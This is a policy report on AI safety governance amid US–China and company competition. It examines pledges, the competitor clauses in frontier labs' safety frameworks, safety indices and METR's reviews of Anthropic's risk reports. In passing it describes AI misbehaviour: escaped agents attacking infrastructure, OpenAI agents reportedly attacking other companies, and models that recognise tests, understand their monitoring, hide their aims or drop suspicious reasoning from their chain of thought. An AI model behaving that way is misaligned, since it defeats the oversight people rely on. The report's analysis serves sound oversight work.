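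The United States and China have also begun to talk directly. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026) writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump spoke of agreement on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while in the Chinese account, AI should stay "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

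| Agreement | Written? | Legally binding? | Can others check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit declarations, 2023–2026 | Yes | No | No inspections |
| Council of Europe convention on AI, 2024 | Yes | Yes, for states that ratify it | Members report to each other; it concerns human rights and democracy, and states may leave out national security |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Announced by the United States | No known legal duty | Each side sees only what the other sends |
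| US–China "joint guardrails", November 2026 | No published terms | No | Nothing specific to check |

The incident channel is probably the most useful of the American and Chinese steps, even though it does not limit AI development. If an escaped American agent attacked a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might mistake it for a deliberate attack by the United States. A quick, credible explanation through the channel could prevent a war. But the United States would have to know about the escape and be willing to admit it, and the channel would not stop the agent.

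Wider agreement looks unlikely for now. Parekh reports that the United States rejected a call on AI by 20 nations and the EU, and that Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that his country would refuse any "globalist" scheme to control the technology. Chatham House adds that because the UN usually decides by consensus, its texts tend to include only what the least willing member will accept.

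### Do rival states weaken each other's rules?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that governments are removing safeguards because each fears that another will win the AI race, and that this makes all of them less safe. Abiri calls the belief behind this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it depends on three assumptions: that a lead in AI lasts, that regulation slows a country down substantially, and that getting ahead without safeguards makes a country more secure.

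Abiri disputes the first assumption by noting that the performance gap between leading American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. A country that gives up safety rules for a few months' advantage may soon lose the advantage and still lack the rules. Abiri disputes the second by citing companies that say clear rules make their work easier, and research that has generally found environmental regulation to have small effects on competitiveness. The third assumption fails because the same race spreads tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons to everyone, and could end with systems that no government can control.

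The case against strict rules has powerful supporters. Vice President Vance, whom Abiri quotes, told the Paris summit that too many rules might destroy the industry in its infancy. OpenAI told the American government in 2025 that China's Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. If strict rules hold back the more careful country, the less careful one may build the most powerful systems first and set the world's standards. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives this argument some support, since a leader that is less far ahead has less room for precautions.

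Abiri's evidence is weakest on whether regulation harms competitiveness. Car makers had years to adapt to emission standards, and a six-month delay did not risk permanent defeat. Abiri also claims that investment flows towards regulated markets. This is hard to reconcile with the American and Chinese dominance of AI spending that Chatham House describes, though Europe trailed in technology long before the AI Act. The shrinking performance gap makes a lead less valuable if rivals always catch up, but it also means that even a short delay could lose the lead, and recursive self-improvement might then make the loss permanent.

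Abiri is more persuasive on the third assumption. The danger from a model that escapes control does not depend much on its developer's nationality, and an American lead gained by skipping tests would do little to protect Americans from an accident caused by an American model.

It is also unclear how far rivalry has weakened the rules. Trump justified his order against state AI laws by citing the need to win the AI race, and European officials openly worry about acting alone. But companies would lobby against costly rules even without a foreign rival, and New York and Illinois passed their laws despite talk of competition with China.

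The fear of losing the lead to a rival country is a stronger argument against some rules than others. The EU's market rules apply equally to American and Chinese developers that sell in Europe, so they give neither an obvious advantage there. Incident reports and outside inspections take staff time but need not delay a model for long. A country with a six-month lead would keep most of it during a two-week inspection, but would lose all of it in a compulsory six-month halt if its rival kept working. A government considering a halt would therefore want to know whether its rival was stopping too, and none of the present agreements would let it find out.

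## What the companies have promised and on what conditions

Like a government, a company that considers halting a dangerous project worries that its rivals may keep working. Since 2023, frontier developers have promised in various ways to hold back models they cannot make safe. Several now make part of that promise depend on what their competitors do.

### Joint pledges from 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to test models before release, protect unreleased model weights and share information about risks, but they did not agree on any level of danger at which they would stop.

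Sixteen companies, including xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, went further at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each agreed to publish a safety framework and to set thresholds above which it would consider a model's risks intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The pledge made no exception for competition. But each company sets its own thresholds, so it can avoid having to stop by setting them high.

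The White House accord of 29 September 2026 contains no comparable duty. Six company leaders signed it with President Trump: Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The one-page document sets out four layers of control, whose wording appears in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*:

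1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

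The first layer applies during training, so it covers unreleased models, which many legal duties do not. But the accord lets the company decide what counts as a problem and how to fix it. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) pointed out that the accord also sets no penalties and does not settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. A company could therefore hire a lenient auditor to confirm that undemanding controls were working as intended.

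The companies agreed to meet regularly to write standards, which might fill some of these gaps. Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not explain what it would do. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms less generously, writing that the companies were to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

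### Could consumer-protection law enforce the accord?

Trump called the accord "morally binding", which has no legal effect. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the US committee that screens foreign investment noted that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, and that the word "will" appears only where the companies agree to hold meetings. The former official argued that a government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody could ever prove that a company had broken such a promise.

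This reading is slightly too harsh. In a later sentence, also quoted by The Tribune, the signatories state that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", a claim about their own conduct that could matter in court. Londono (2026) suggests in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, could punish companies that break their word. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally prefers self-regulation to new laws.

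The FTC enforces a general ban on deceptive and unfair business practices. To prove deception, it must show that a company made a claim likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. If a company told customers that an outside auditor had checked its controls when none had, the FTC would have a strong case. It would have a much weaker case against a company that hired a lenient auditor, because the accord sets no standard for audits. A company that openly withdrew from the accord would probably not be deceiving anyone after that.

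The FTC can call a practice unfair even if the company broke no promise, but it must show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid. Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *A view from DC* that Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the agency, insisted on this requirement in 2024 when he opposed a penalty for the maker of an AI writing tool that could produce fake reviews. By the same reasoning, the FTC would struggle to act against a dangerous model that had not yet hurt anybody.

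Even a successful case might not deter a large developer. For a first violation, the FTC usually obtains an order to stop the practice and can seek fines only if the company later breaks that order.

The FTC has shown some willingness to enforce. It opened an investigation of several leading AI companies after cyberattacks by AI agents in the summer, and expects to demand documents and testimony from executives, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). But Ferguson told a Senate committee in April that the agency must "not become the general all-purpose AI regulator". Lima-Strong (2026) reports in *Transcript* that only two of the agency's five seats were filled at the time, partly because Trump had fired its Democratic members. Ferguson denied that the White House had tried to influence particular cases. Still, commissioners the president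 can dismiss may be reluctant to enforce his accord more strictly than he wants.

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, called self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure" and asked Congress to act (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). Consumer-protection law might stop a company from lying about its safety work, but it cannot make the company promise more than it wants to or keep a promise it has publicly withdrawn.

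### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

The companies' own safety frameworks are longer and more specific than the joint pledges. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set levels of safeguards, with stricter levels for more capable models. Anthropic promised that if its models became too capable for the safeguards it had ready, it would pause training until the safeguards caught up. It could loosen this rule only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

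Version 2.0, released in October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, but widened the exception. Under a footnote, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival passed the same danger threshold without equivalent protections. The company would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the general commitment. It separates the company's own plans, which do not depend on its rivals, from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

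The two standards differ most for models that could dramatically speed up AI research. Under the recommendations, a developer should be able to make a strong argument that not even a hostile state could use or steal such a model to cause a catastrophe, and that not even the developer's own chief executive could get around the controls. Anthropic itself plans to start ambitious security projects, keep and analyse records of all important development work, examine its models for dangerous tendencies and publish the results. Even if it completes this work, it may be unable to make that argument.

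Anthropic still has some firm commitments. It must keep or improve its protections against people using its models to make chemical and biological weapons, including filters that block dangerous requests. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and outsiders must review any report that covers the most capable models and leaves out important information. If Anthropic concludes that an unreleased model it uses internally poses significantly more risk than its public ones, it must publish a discussion of that model within 30 days. California's law, by contrast, requires only a confidential summary for officials.

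Most of these commitments require the company to explain what it is doing but leave it free to go ahead. The safety goals in a separate "roadmap" are explicitly "not hard commitments", but Anthropic takes at least some of them seriously. It planned to become at least as good at finding ways around its own weapons filters as the outsiders it pays to do so. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reached that goal on 6 October, almost three months early.

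Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but even a long laboratory trial left it unclear how much they would help an attacker. Second, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. RAND had judged that security against the most capable states was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

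Anthropic considered defining the future safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy. Admitting the problem openly was better. Still, the first reason for dropping the commitment is weaker than the other two. If nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous, a cautious policy would apply the stricter safeguards until somebody can, as Anthropic says it did under the old rules.

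Anthropic also overstates the contrast with its earlier policy, which it says applied regardless of whether other developers acted similarly. The 2024 footnote already contained an exception based on other developers' conduct, which Version 3.0 made the general rule.

### Revisions since February

Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May 2026, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.2 strengthened outside checks by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, request external reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. None of the substantive changes listed restores the promise to pause or alters the commitments about competitors. Version 3.1 clarifies that Anthropic can still pause whenever it thinks fit, which any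 company can do without a policy.

Version 3.1 also reworded the threshold for automated AI research. In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, but Anthropic explained that it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve. That is probably harder to achieve, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power. Anthropic says the substance did not change significantly, but anyone who had relied on the productivity reading would now expect the safeguards later.

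A simple count of companies that have "moved their thresholds" is therefore hard to interpret. In March 2025, Anthropic extended its policy to another danger by adding a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The 2026 rewording, by contrast, may have delayed a safeguard. Both would count as moved thresholds, but a company that left its threshold alone and weakened what happens when a model crosses it would not be counted.

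The rewrite also affects the policy's legal force. California makes it illegal for a large developer to break its published safety framework, but Anthropic meets the state's requirements through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Breaking the Responsible Scaling Policy might therefore not violate that rule, although California also forbids materially false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi lists criticisms by Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode. Calvin calls the compliance document weaker and says it has no binding provisions on internal use.

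### What Anthropic promises about its competitors

Appendix A of version 3.0 contains the competitor clauses. The two that can require a delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which for now means those that meet the AI research threshold.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close, it must delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
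- If Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to catch up. It need not delay.

No clause requires a delay when several companies are closely matched and at least one is careless, which is when competition is most dangerous. The clauses also don't require one when Anthropic cannot tell how careful its rivals are, which will probably be common because companies keep much of their safety work secret.

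These clauses may already matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the AI research threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the direction of the company's research.

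If a highly capable model is imminent, Anthropic would have to delay only if one of the first two clauses applied. It could hardly claim clear evidence that OpenAI and Google were far behind. Anthropic would also struggle to find strong evidence that every rival had contained the risk, because OpenAI's agents attacked other companies in the summer. So the appendix probably requires no delay, even though Anthropic says that the threshold has been met.

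The outside review has had more effect. The testing organisation METR examined private material for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold, almost four months before the company's announcement. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the review but could not stop METR from disclosing that information had been removed. Outsiders therefore learned of a disagreement about the threshold, but under Appendix A it does not oblige anyone to slow down.

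### Clauses in the other companies' frameworks

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the most detailed competitor clause. Normally, OpenAI cannot release a model with a "high" capability in an area such as biology until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model with a "critical" capability needs safeguards during development too. But if OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has released such a model without comparable protections, it may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards". It must then announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

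These conditions prevent OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to the level of its worst competitor's, but allow it to come close. If three companies adopted the clause and a fourth had almost no safeguards, all three could lower theirs to just above the fourth's. Each might truthfully say that it had added little to the existing risk.

Google DeepMind's clause is broader and vaguer. Its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 described the safeguards as fully effective only if the whole industry adopted them, and stated that the company's own adoption "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". The clause does not set a minimum, a standard of evidence or a duty to announce the decision.

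Meta built a comparison with rivals into its definition of danger. Under its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, it would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" someone to cause one of several catastrophes, if it could not reduce the risk. The catastrophe also had to be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way with existing tools. Once a rival had released an equally dangerous model, Meta could argue that its own was no longer unique and so fell outside the definition, without having to relax any safeguard.

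xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 instead relied on test scores. The company aimed to release a model only if it answered fewer than one in 20 questions in restricted areas such as weapons, and gave dishonest answers less than half the time on a particular test. These limits do not depend on competitors. But they measure how often a model misbehaves on a fixed set of questions, which may reveal little about a model that recognises tests. An attacker who can ask a question 20 different ways may also need only one answer.

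### A dangerous model after a rival's release

Suppose a company finds that its new model could help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. Suppose also that a rival has already released a similar model with weak safeguards. The table applies version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework and the other companies' 2025 frameworks to this case.

| Company | If no rival had such a model | After the rival's release |
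|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Keep at least its existing weapons filters, access controls and security | The same |
| OpenAI | Sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before release | May use weaker safeguards, if they are still better than the rival's |
| Google DeepMind | Have senior managers approve a safety argument before general release | May decide not to follow the framework |
| Meta | Stop development if it cannot reduce the risk | May conclude that the model is no longer dangerous enough to stop |
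| xAI | Meet its limit on answers to restricted questions | The same |

Anthropic's weapons protections do not depend on its rivals, so it does better here than the criticism of version 3.0 might suggest. If Anthropic knew that the industry's overall risk was high and justified going ahead mainly on the grounds that it added little to that risk, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would both have to approve. It would also have to explain how its safeguards compared with its competitors' and what it had done to seek regulation. But it would not have to hold the model back if these protections turned out to be inadequate.

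The ranking would change if the model could instead automate AI research. Anthropic's clauses would then require no delay as long as the rival was careless. OpenAI also tracks self-improvement, and its normal safeguards would apply until it had confirmed that the rival's were worse.

OpenAI may relax a safeguard only if it has good evidence that a rival is being careless, while Anthropic must delay only if it has good evidence that its rivals are being careful or that it is ahead of them. When nobody knows what the others are doing, OpenAI's rule therefore favours caution and Anthropic's favours going ahead. The advantage of OpenAI's rule lasts only as long as the company keeps it, and either company can rewrite its policy.

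### Does a lone pause help the least careful developer?

Anthropic's main defence is that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because companies with the weakest protections would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. The argument is serious because a pause by one of several equal competitors might delay a dangerous technology only slightly while removing the competitor most likely to notice the danger.

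Any company can argue that it should not pause while less responsible rivals continue, and executives usually believe that their own company is more responsible than its rivals. If each one refuses to pause because the others are worse, nobody pauses, and the public is no safer than if none of them had cared. Even a sincere promise therefore gives no protection from competition if it lapses when rivals press ahead.

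The formal models do not fully support either side. In Gan's scenario, restraint by one of three companies achieved about a quarter as much as a rule for all three would, but in other cases rivals responded by speeding up. Anthropic's first clause follows the same logic as the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a company with a clear lead can take precautions and still win.

Its second clause suits the assurance problem, in which each company prefers to be careful only if the others are. But if all the companies adopted it, each could wait for the others to prove they were careful. To get out of the race, at least one company would have to take precautions before it had proof, or an outsider would have to give all of them proof at once.

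The audits in the White House accord could in principle supply it. But as written, the accord sends the results to a committee of each company's board, so rivals may never see them. If the companies used their regular meetings to agree on a common standard and published the audit results, Anthropic could better judge whether its second clause applied.

How much a company loses by pausing alone also depends on how much influence it keeps when it is no longer first. After the accord, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place", which Calvin criticised. But thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Amodei now accepts that a company can lead a "race to the top" from second place. If so, Anthropic could accept a pause that lost it the lead but kept it near the front, and could have promised one. A year-long pause would be harder to defend on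 these grounds, because by then Anthropic might be unable to catch rivals whose models were helping to build their successors.

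## How far companies keep their promises

Outsiders cannot see most of the safety work at AI companies, so they can only partly check whether the companies keep their promises. Several groups have tried to score companies on the work that is visible. In the broadest comparison, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the best overall grade was a C+.

### The AI Safety Index

The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, press reports, published test results and a survey of the companies. They sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best, using a fixed standard rather than comparing the companies with each other. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then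 averaged the six domains, counting an A as 4 points and an F as 0.

| Company | Overall grade and score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | D+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | B− | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | B− | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | F | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D− | F | D | Yes |
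| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | F | D | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D− | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D− | No |

The letters round down, so small differences can look large. Anthropic missed a B− by 0.04 points, and xAI missed a D− by 0.05.

Existential safety is the domain most relevant to a catastrophe driven by competition. It covers a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, its monitoring of the models it uses internally, its safety research and its support for outside researchers. The reviewers gave some credit for Anthropic's filters and Google DeepMind's monitoring commitments, but called the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate". Existential safety makes up only a sixth of the overall grade, so much of this weakness doesn't show there. Anthropic would have kept its C+ even with an F in that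 domain.

The reviewers' recommendations are more informative than the grades, particularly about who can stop a model. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. The reviewers could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release without the executives' agreement. They found no procedure at xAI for linking dangerous test results to release decisions. Under pressure from a rival, all three companies would therefore depend heavily on the judgement of the people most responsible for keeping up with it.

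### Silence, open models and a campaigning scorer

All three companies that failed overall were among the four that did not answer the survey. Not answering probably lowered their grades, since reviewers could credit only what they could see. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it often cannot distinguish poor safety work from poor disclosure, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. xAI's grade fell from a D in the previous edition, perhaps partly because it stopped answering the survey. The institute also added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, and one reviewer, so a small change in a grade may not mean that a company's conduct changed.

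Mistral objected that the method penalises open-weight developers. It told Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, that its customers decide how to deploy its models and can add the safety controls they need. This is a fair reply to a complaint about missing filters, but it does not explain what Mistral would do about a model that was dangerous no matter who used it. Customers who meant harm would be unlikely to add controls to such a model.

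The institute also campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until the technology is controllable and has public support. Its website, where Cumming (2025) published *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announces a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. Two of the 37 indicators are whether a company has endorsed the call for a ban and whether it answered the institute's survey. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute, but nobody outside the panel can tell how many because the individual grades are confidential.

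Several reviewers also hold strong views. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, which lobbies for AI regulation. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has asked companies to prove that the yearly risk of losing control is below one in 100 million, the level he says applies to nuclear reactors. Every company would fail that standard. A panel less worried about AI might have given higher grades for the same conduct, but it would still have had to explain why executives can overrule their safety advisers. According to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), a separate assessment at the University of California, Berkeley, in April 2026 also found gaps in risk assessment and documentation at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta.

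### Checking the pledges of 2023 and 2024

The index measures companies against its reviewers' idea of good practice. Scoring companies on what they promised is a stricter test of whether they keep their word. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) does this by turning the eight commitments of 2023 into a detailed scoring rubric and applying it to the public conduct of the 16 companies that had signed them.

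The 16 companies scored 53% on average, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. They scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. This commitment matters in a race because a thief who copies the weights gets a rival's best model and can strip out its safeguards.

A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Security teams have good reasons not to publish their defences, and Wang and colleagues could score only what companies disclosed. However, if a company discloses nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it kept its promise. An average can also hide the most important failure. If the eight commitments counted equally, a company that ignored weight security but kept all its other promises would score 87.5%.

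One part of the Seoul pledge is easier to check. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. The Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai, which signed as Zhipu, still had not published one more than a year after that deadline. The institute's reviewers also told Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full framework. Publishing a document takes little effort and does not slow a company down, so these failures cast doubt on the promise in the same pledge to stop developing a model whose risks are intolerable.

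Companies did better when they faced legal deadlines. As the American and European requirements approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks. Some of them might have done so anyway, but the timing suggests that companies produce these documents more reliably when the law requires them than when they have only pledged to. The reviewers still found that the frameworks sometimes lacked measurable limits, independent audits or a clear decision-maker.

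### An alleged breach of California's law

California made it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework, and within weeks a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of doing so. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026 and treated its ability to carry out cyberattacks as "high". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting against its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

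OpenAI denied the breach. It said that the wording of its framework was ambiguous and that these safeguards were needed only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it did not believe this model could do.

Whichever reading is right, the dispute exposes a weakness in a law that enforces promises companies write for themselves. A company that writes an ambiguous rule can choose the reading that allows a release, and a court may take years to reject it. The law might even encourage vague promises, since an attorney general can more easily prove that a company broke a precise one.

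The EU's Code of Practice is even harder for outsiders to check. The index lists the companies that have signed it, but the detailed reports that could show whether they follow it go to the Commission's AI Office.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A reviewer who can read a company's internal documents can check more than disclosure. METR has done this for Anthropic several times. The most revealing case was its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026), which examined whether a misaligned model, meaning one with aims or tendencies its developer did not intend, might cause a catastrophe while working inside Anthropic or for its customers.

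Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which appeared in August, argues in layers that this is unlikely:

- The models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", meaning that they could not do much harm without somebody noticing.
- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about should cause little harm, and severe misalignment that it has missed, affecting a model's behaviour everywhere, is very unlikely.
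- If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, monitoring and other safeguards would be likely to prevent it in most cases, though only "somewhat likely" if the misalignment were both unknown and pervasive.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of this report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They lacked the deeper access that Anthropic later announced for independent evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing from the company but kept all its conclusions.

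Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk from its models up to July was low. They based this mainly on the first layer, the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed.

One reason for doubt is that the second layer depends heavily on tests. Anthropic warns that its models may recognise tests more often than its researchers believe and may understand how the company monitors them, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The report supports its "very unlikely" judgement with four arguments, two of which support only "somewhat unlikely". Moderate arguments can combine into a strong case only if they would not all fail for the same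 reason, and a model that hides its aims could defeat more than one of them.

The third layer looked weaker to METR than it would to someone who had read only the published report. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to conclude that the company's monitoring was worse than the public evidence suggested. Other companies' published reports might also be too favorable, since a company has more reason to withhold an embarrassing example than a flattering one.

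If the risk is low only because models have limited ability, it will not stay low in a race, because the companies are competing to make models more capable. Anthropic had already raised its own rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" since February, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). For the risk to stay low as models improve, alignment training and monitoring would have to provide the safety that the models' limited ability provides now. METR (2026) had already questioned in March whether Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough, and in May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic prepared revisions in both cases, so the reviews improved its documents, but the doubt about its tests remained in October.

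### Lapses that the company found itself

The August report also disclosed failures that no outsider had noticed. For 11 months, Anthropic's filters against chemical and biological weapons had a gap that the company did not know about. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, lists another case, in which AI agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions. Anthropic had also put pressure on its models' "chain of thought", the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to leave out suspicious thoughts, so people who monitor the reasoning learn less.

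The weapons filters are among Anthropic's firmest commitments, and it has lost customers over them, so the gap was probably a mistake rather than a deliberate breach. A company can believe it is keeping a promise and be wrong for almost a year. Counting known lapses therefore does not show which companies are safer, because Anthropic's record looks worse for having published these failures, and a competitor that never looked for similar gaps would appear to have none.

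For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw test scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the findings as a sign that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for automated research. Anthropic told investors much the same five days later.

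But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would have given competitors "a roadmap" for going faster. The concern about competitors is serious, because publishing evidence of a dangerous speed-up could spread the speed-up to other companies. That concern does not apply to a second evaluator bound to secrecy, and METR found that much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

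### Full marks for a weak promise

Most companies disclose far less than Anthropic. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined 539 documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. Among the general-purpose AI developers in the sample, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. Almost none of the 200 companies mentioned the danger of racing at the expense of safety, which experts in a companion survey ranked among the most severe risks. The sample leaves out several leading developers that were not listed on a stock exchange, so the results do not cover all frontier developers. They still suggest that investors who rely on official documents will learn little about the risks of the race.

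As Saeri and colleagues point out, acknowledging a risk is also different from managing it. Compulsory disclosure can still change conduct, and they cite research finding that British listed companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the government required them to report the figures. But investors can see whether reported emissions fall, whereas nobody can yet measure the chance that a model will escape control. An AI company can therefore improve its report without making its models safer.

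Better access would solve only part of the problem, because even an inspector who saw everything could check only whether a company had kept its promises. Anthropic's policy probably allowed it to continue after it met its threshold for automated research, so an auditor applying that policy could find the company fully compliant.

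## How companies acted when restraint was costly

In November 2026, Anthropic postponed training its next model, although the competitor clauses in its policy probably did not require it to. By then, OpenAI had twice stopped training its most capable models. These decisions are the closest available test of whether companies will show restraint despite competition, because each one risked letting rivals gain an advantage.

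### Mythos, Astra and the first pauses

The first and longest delay ran from February to June, when Anthropic kept Mythos, its model with exceptional hacking ability, from general release. Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary. Outsiders cannot check that estimate because they do not know how far ahead Anthropic was. But the delay began in the same month that Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, so dropping the promise did not immediately make the company unwilling to hold back a model.

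Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it in April, even though the company had withheld it from the public. A developer's own researchers can also still use a model that is withheld from customers, so the decision may have cost Anthropic sales without slowing its work on the next model.

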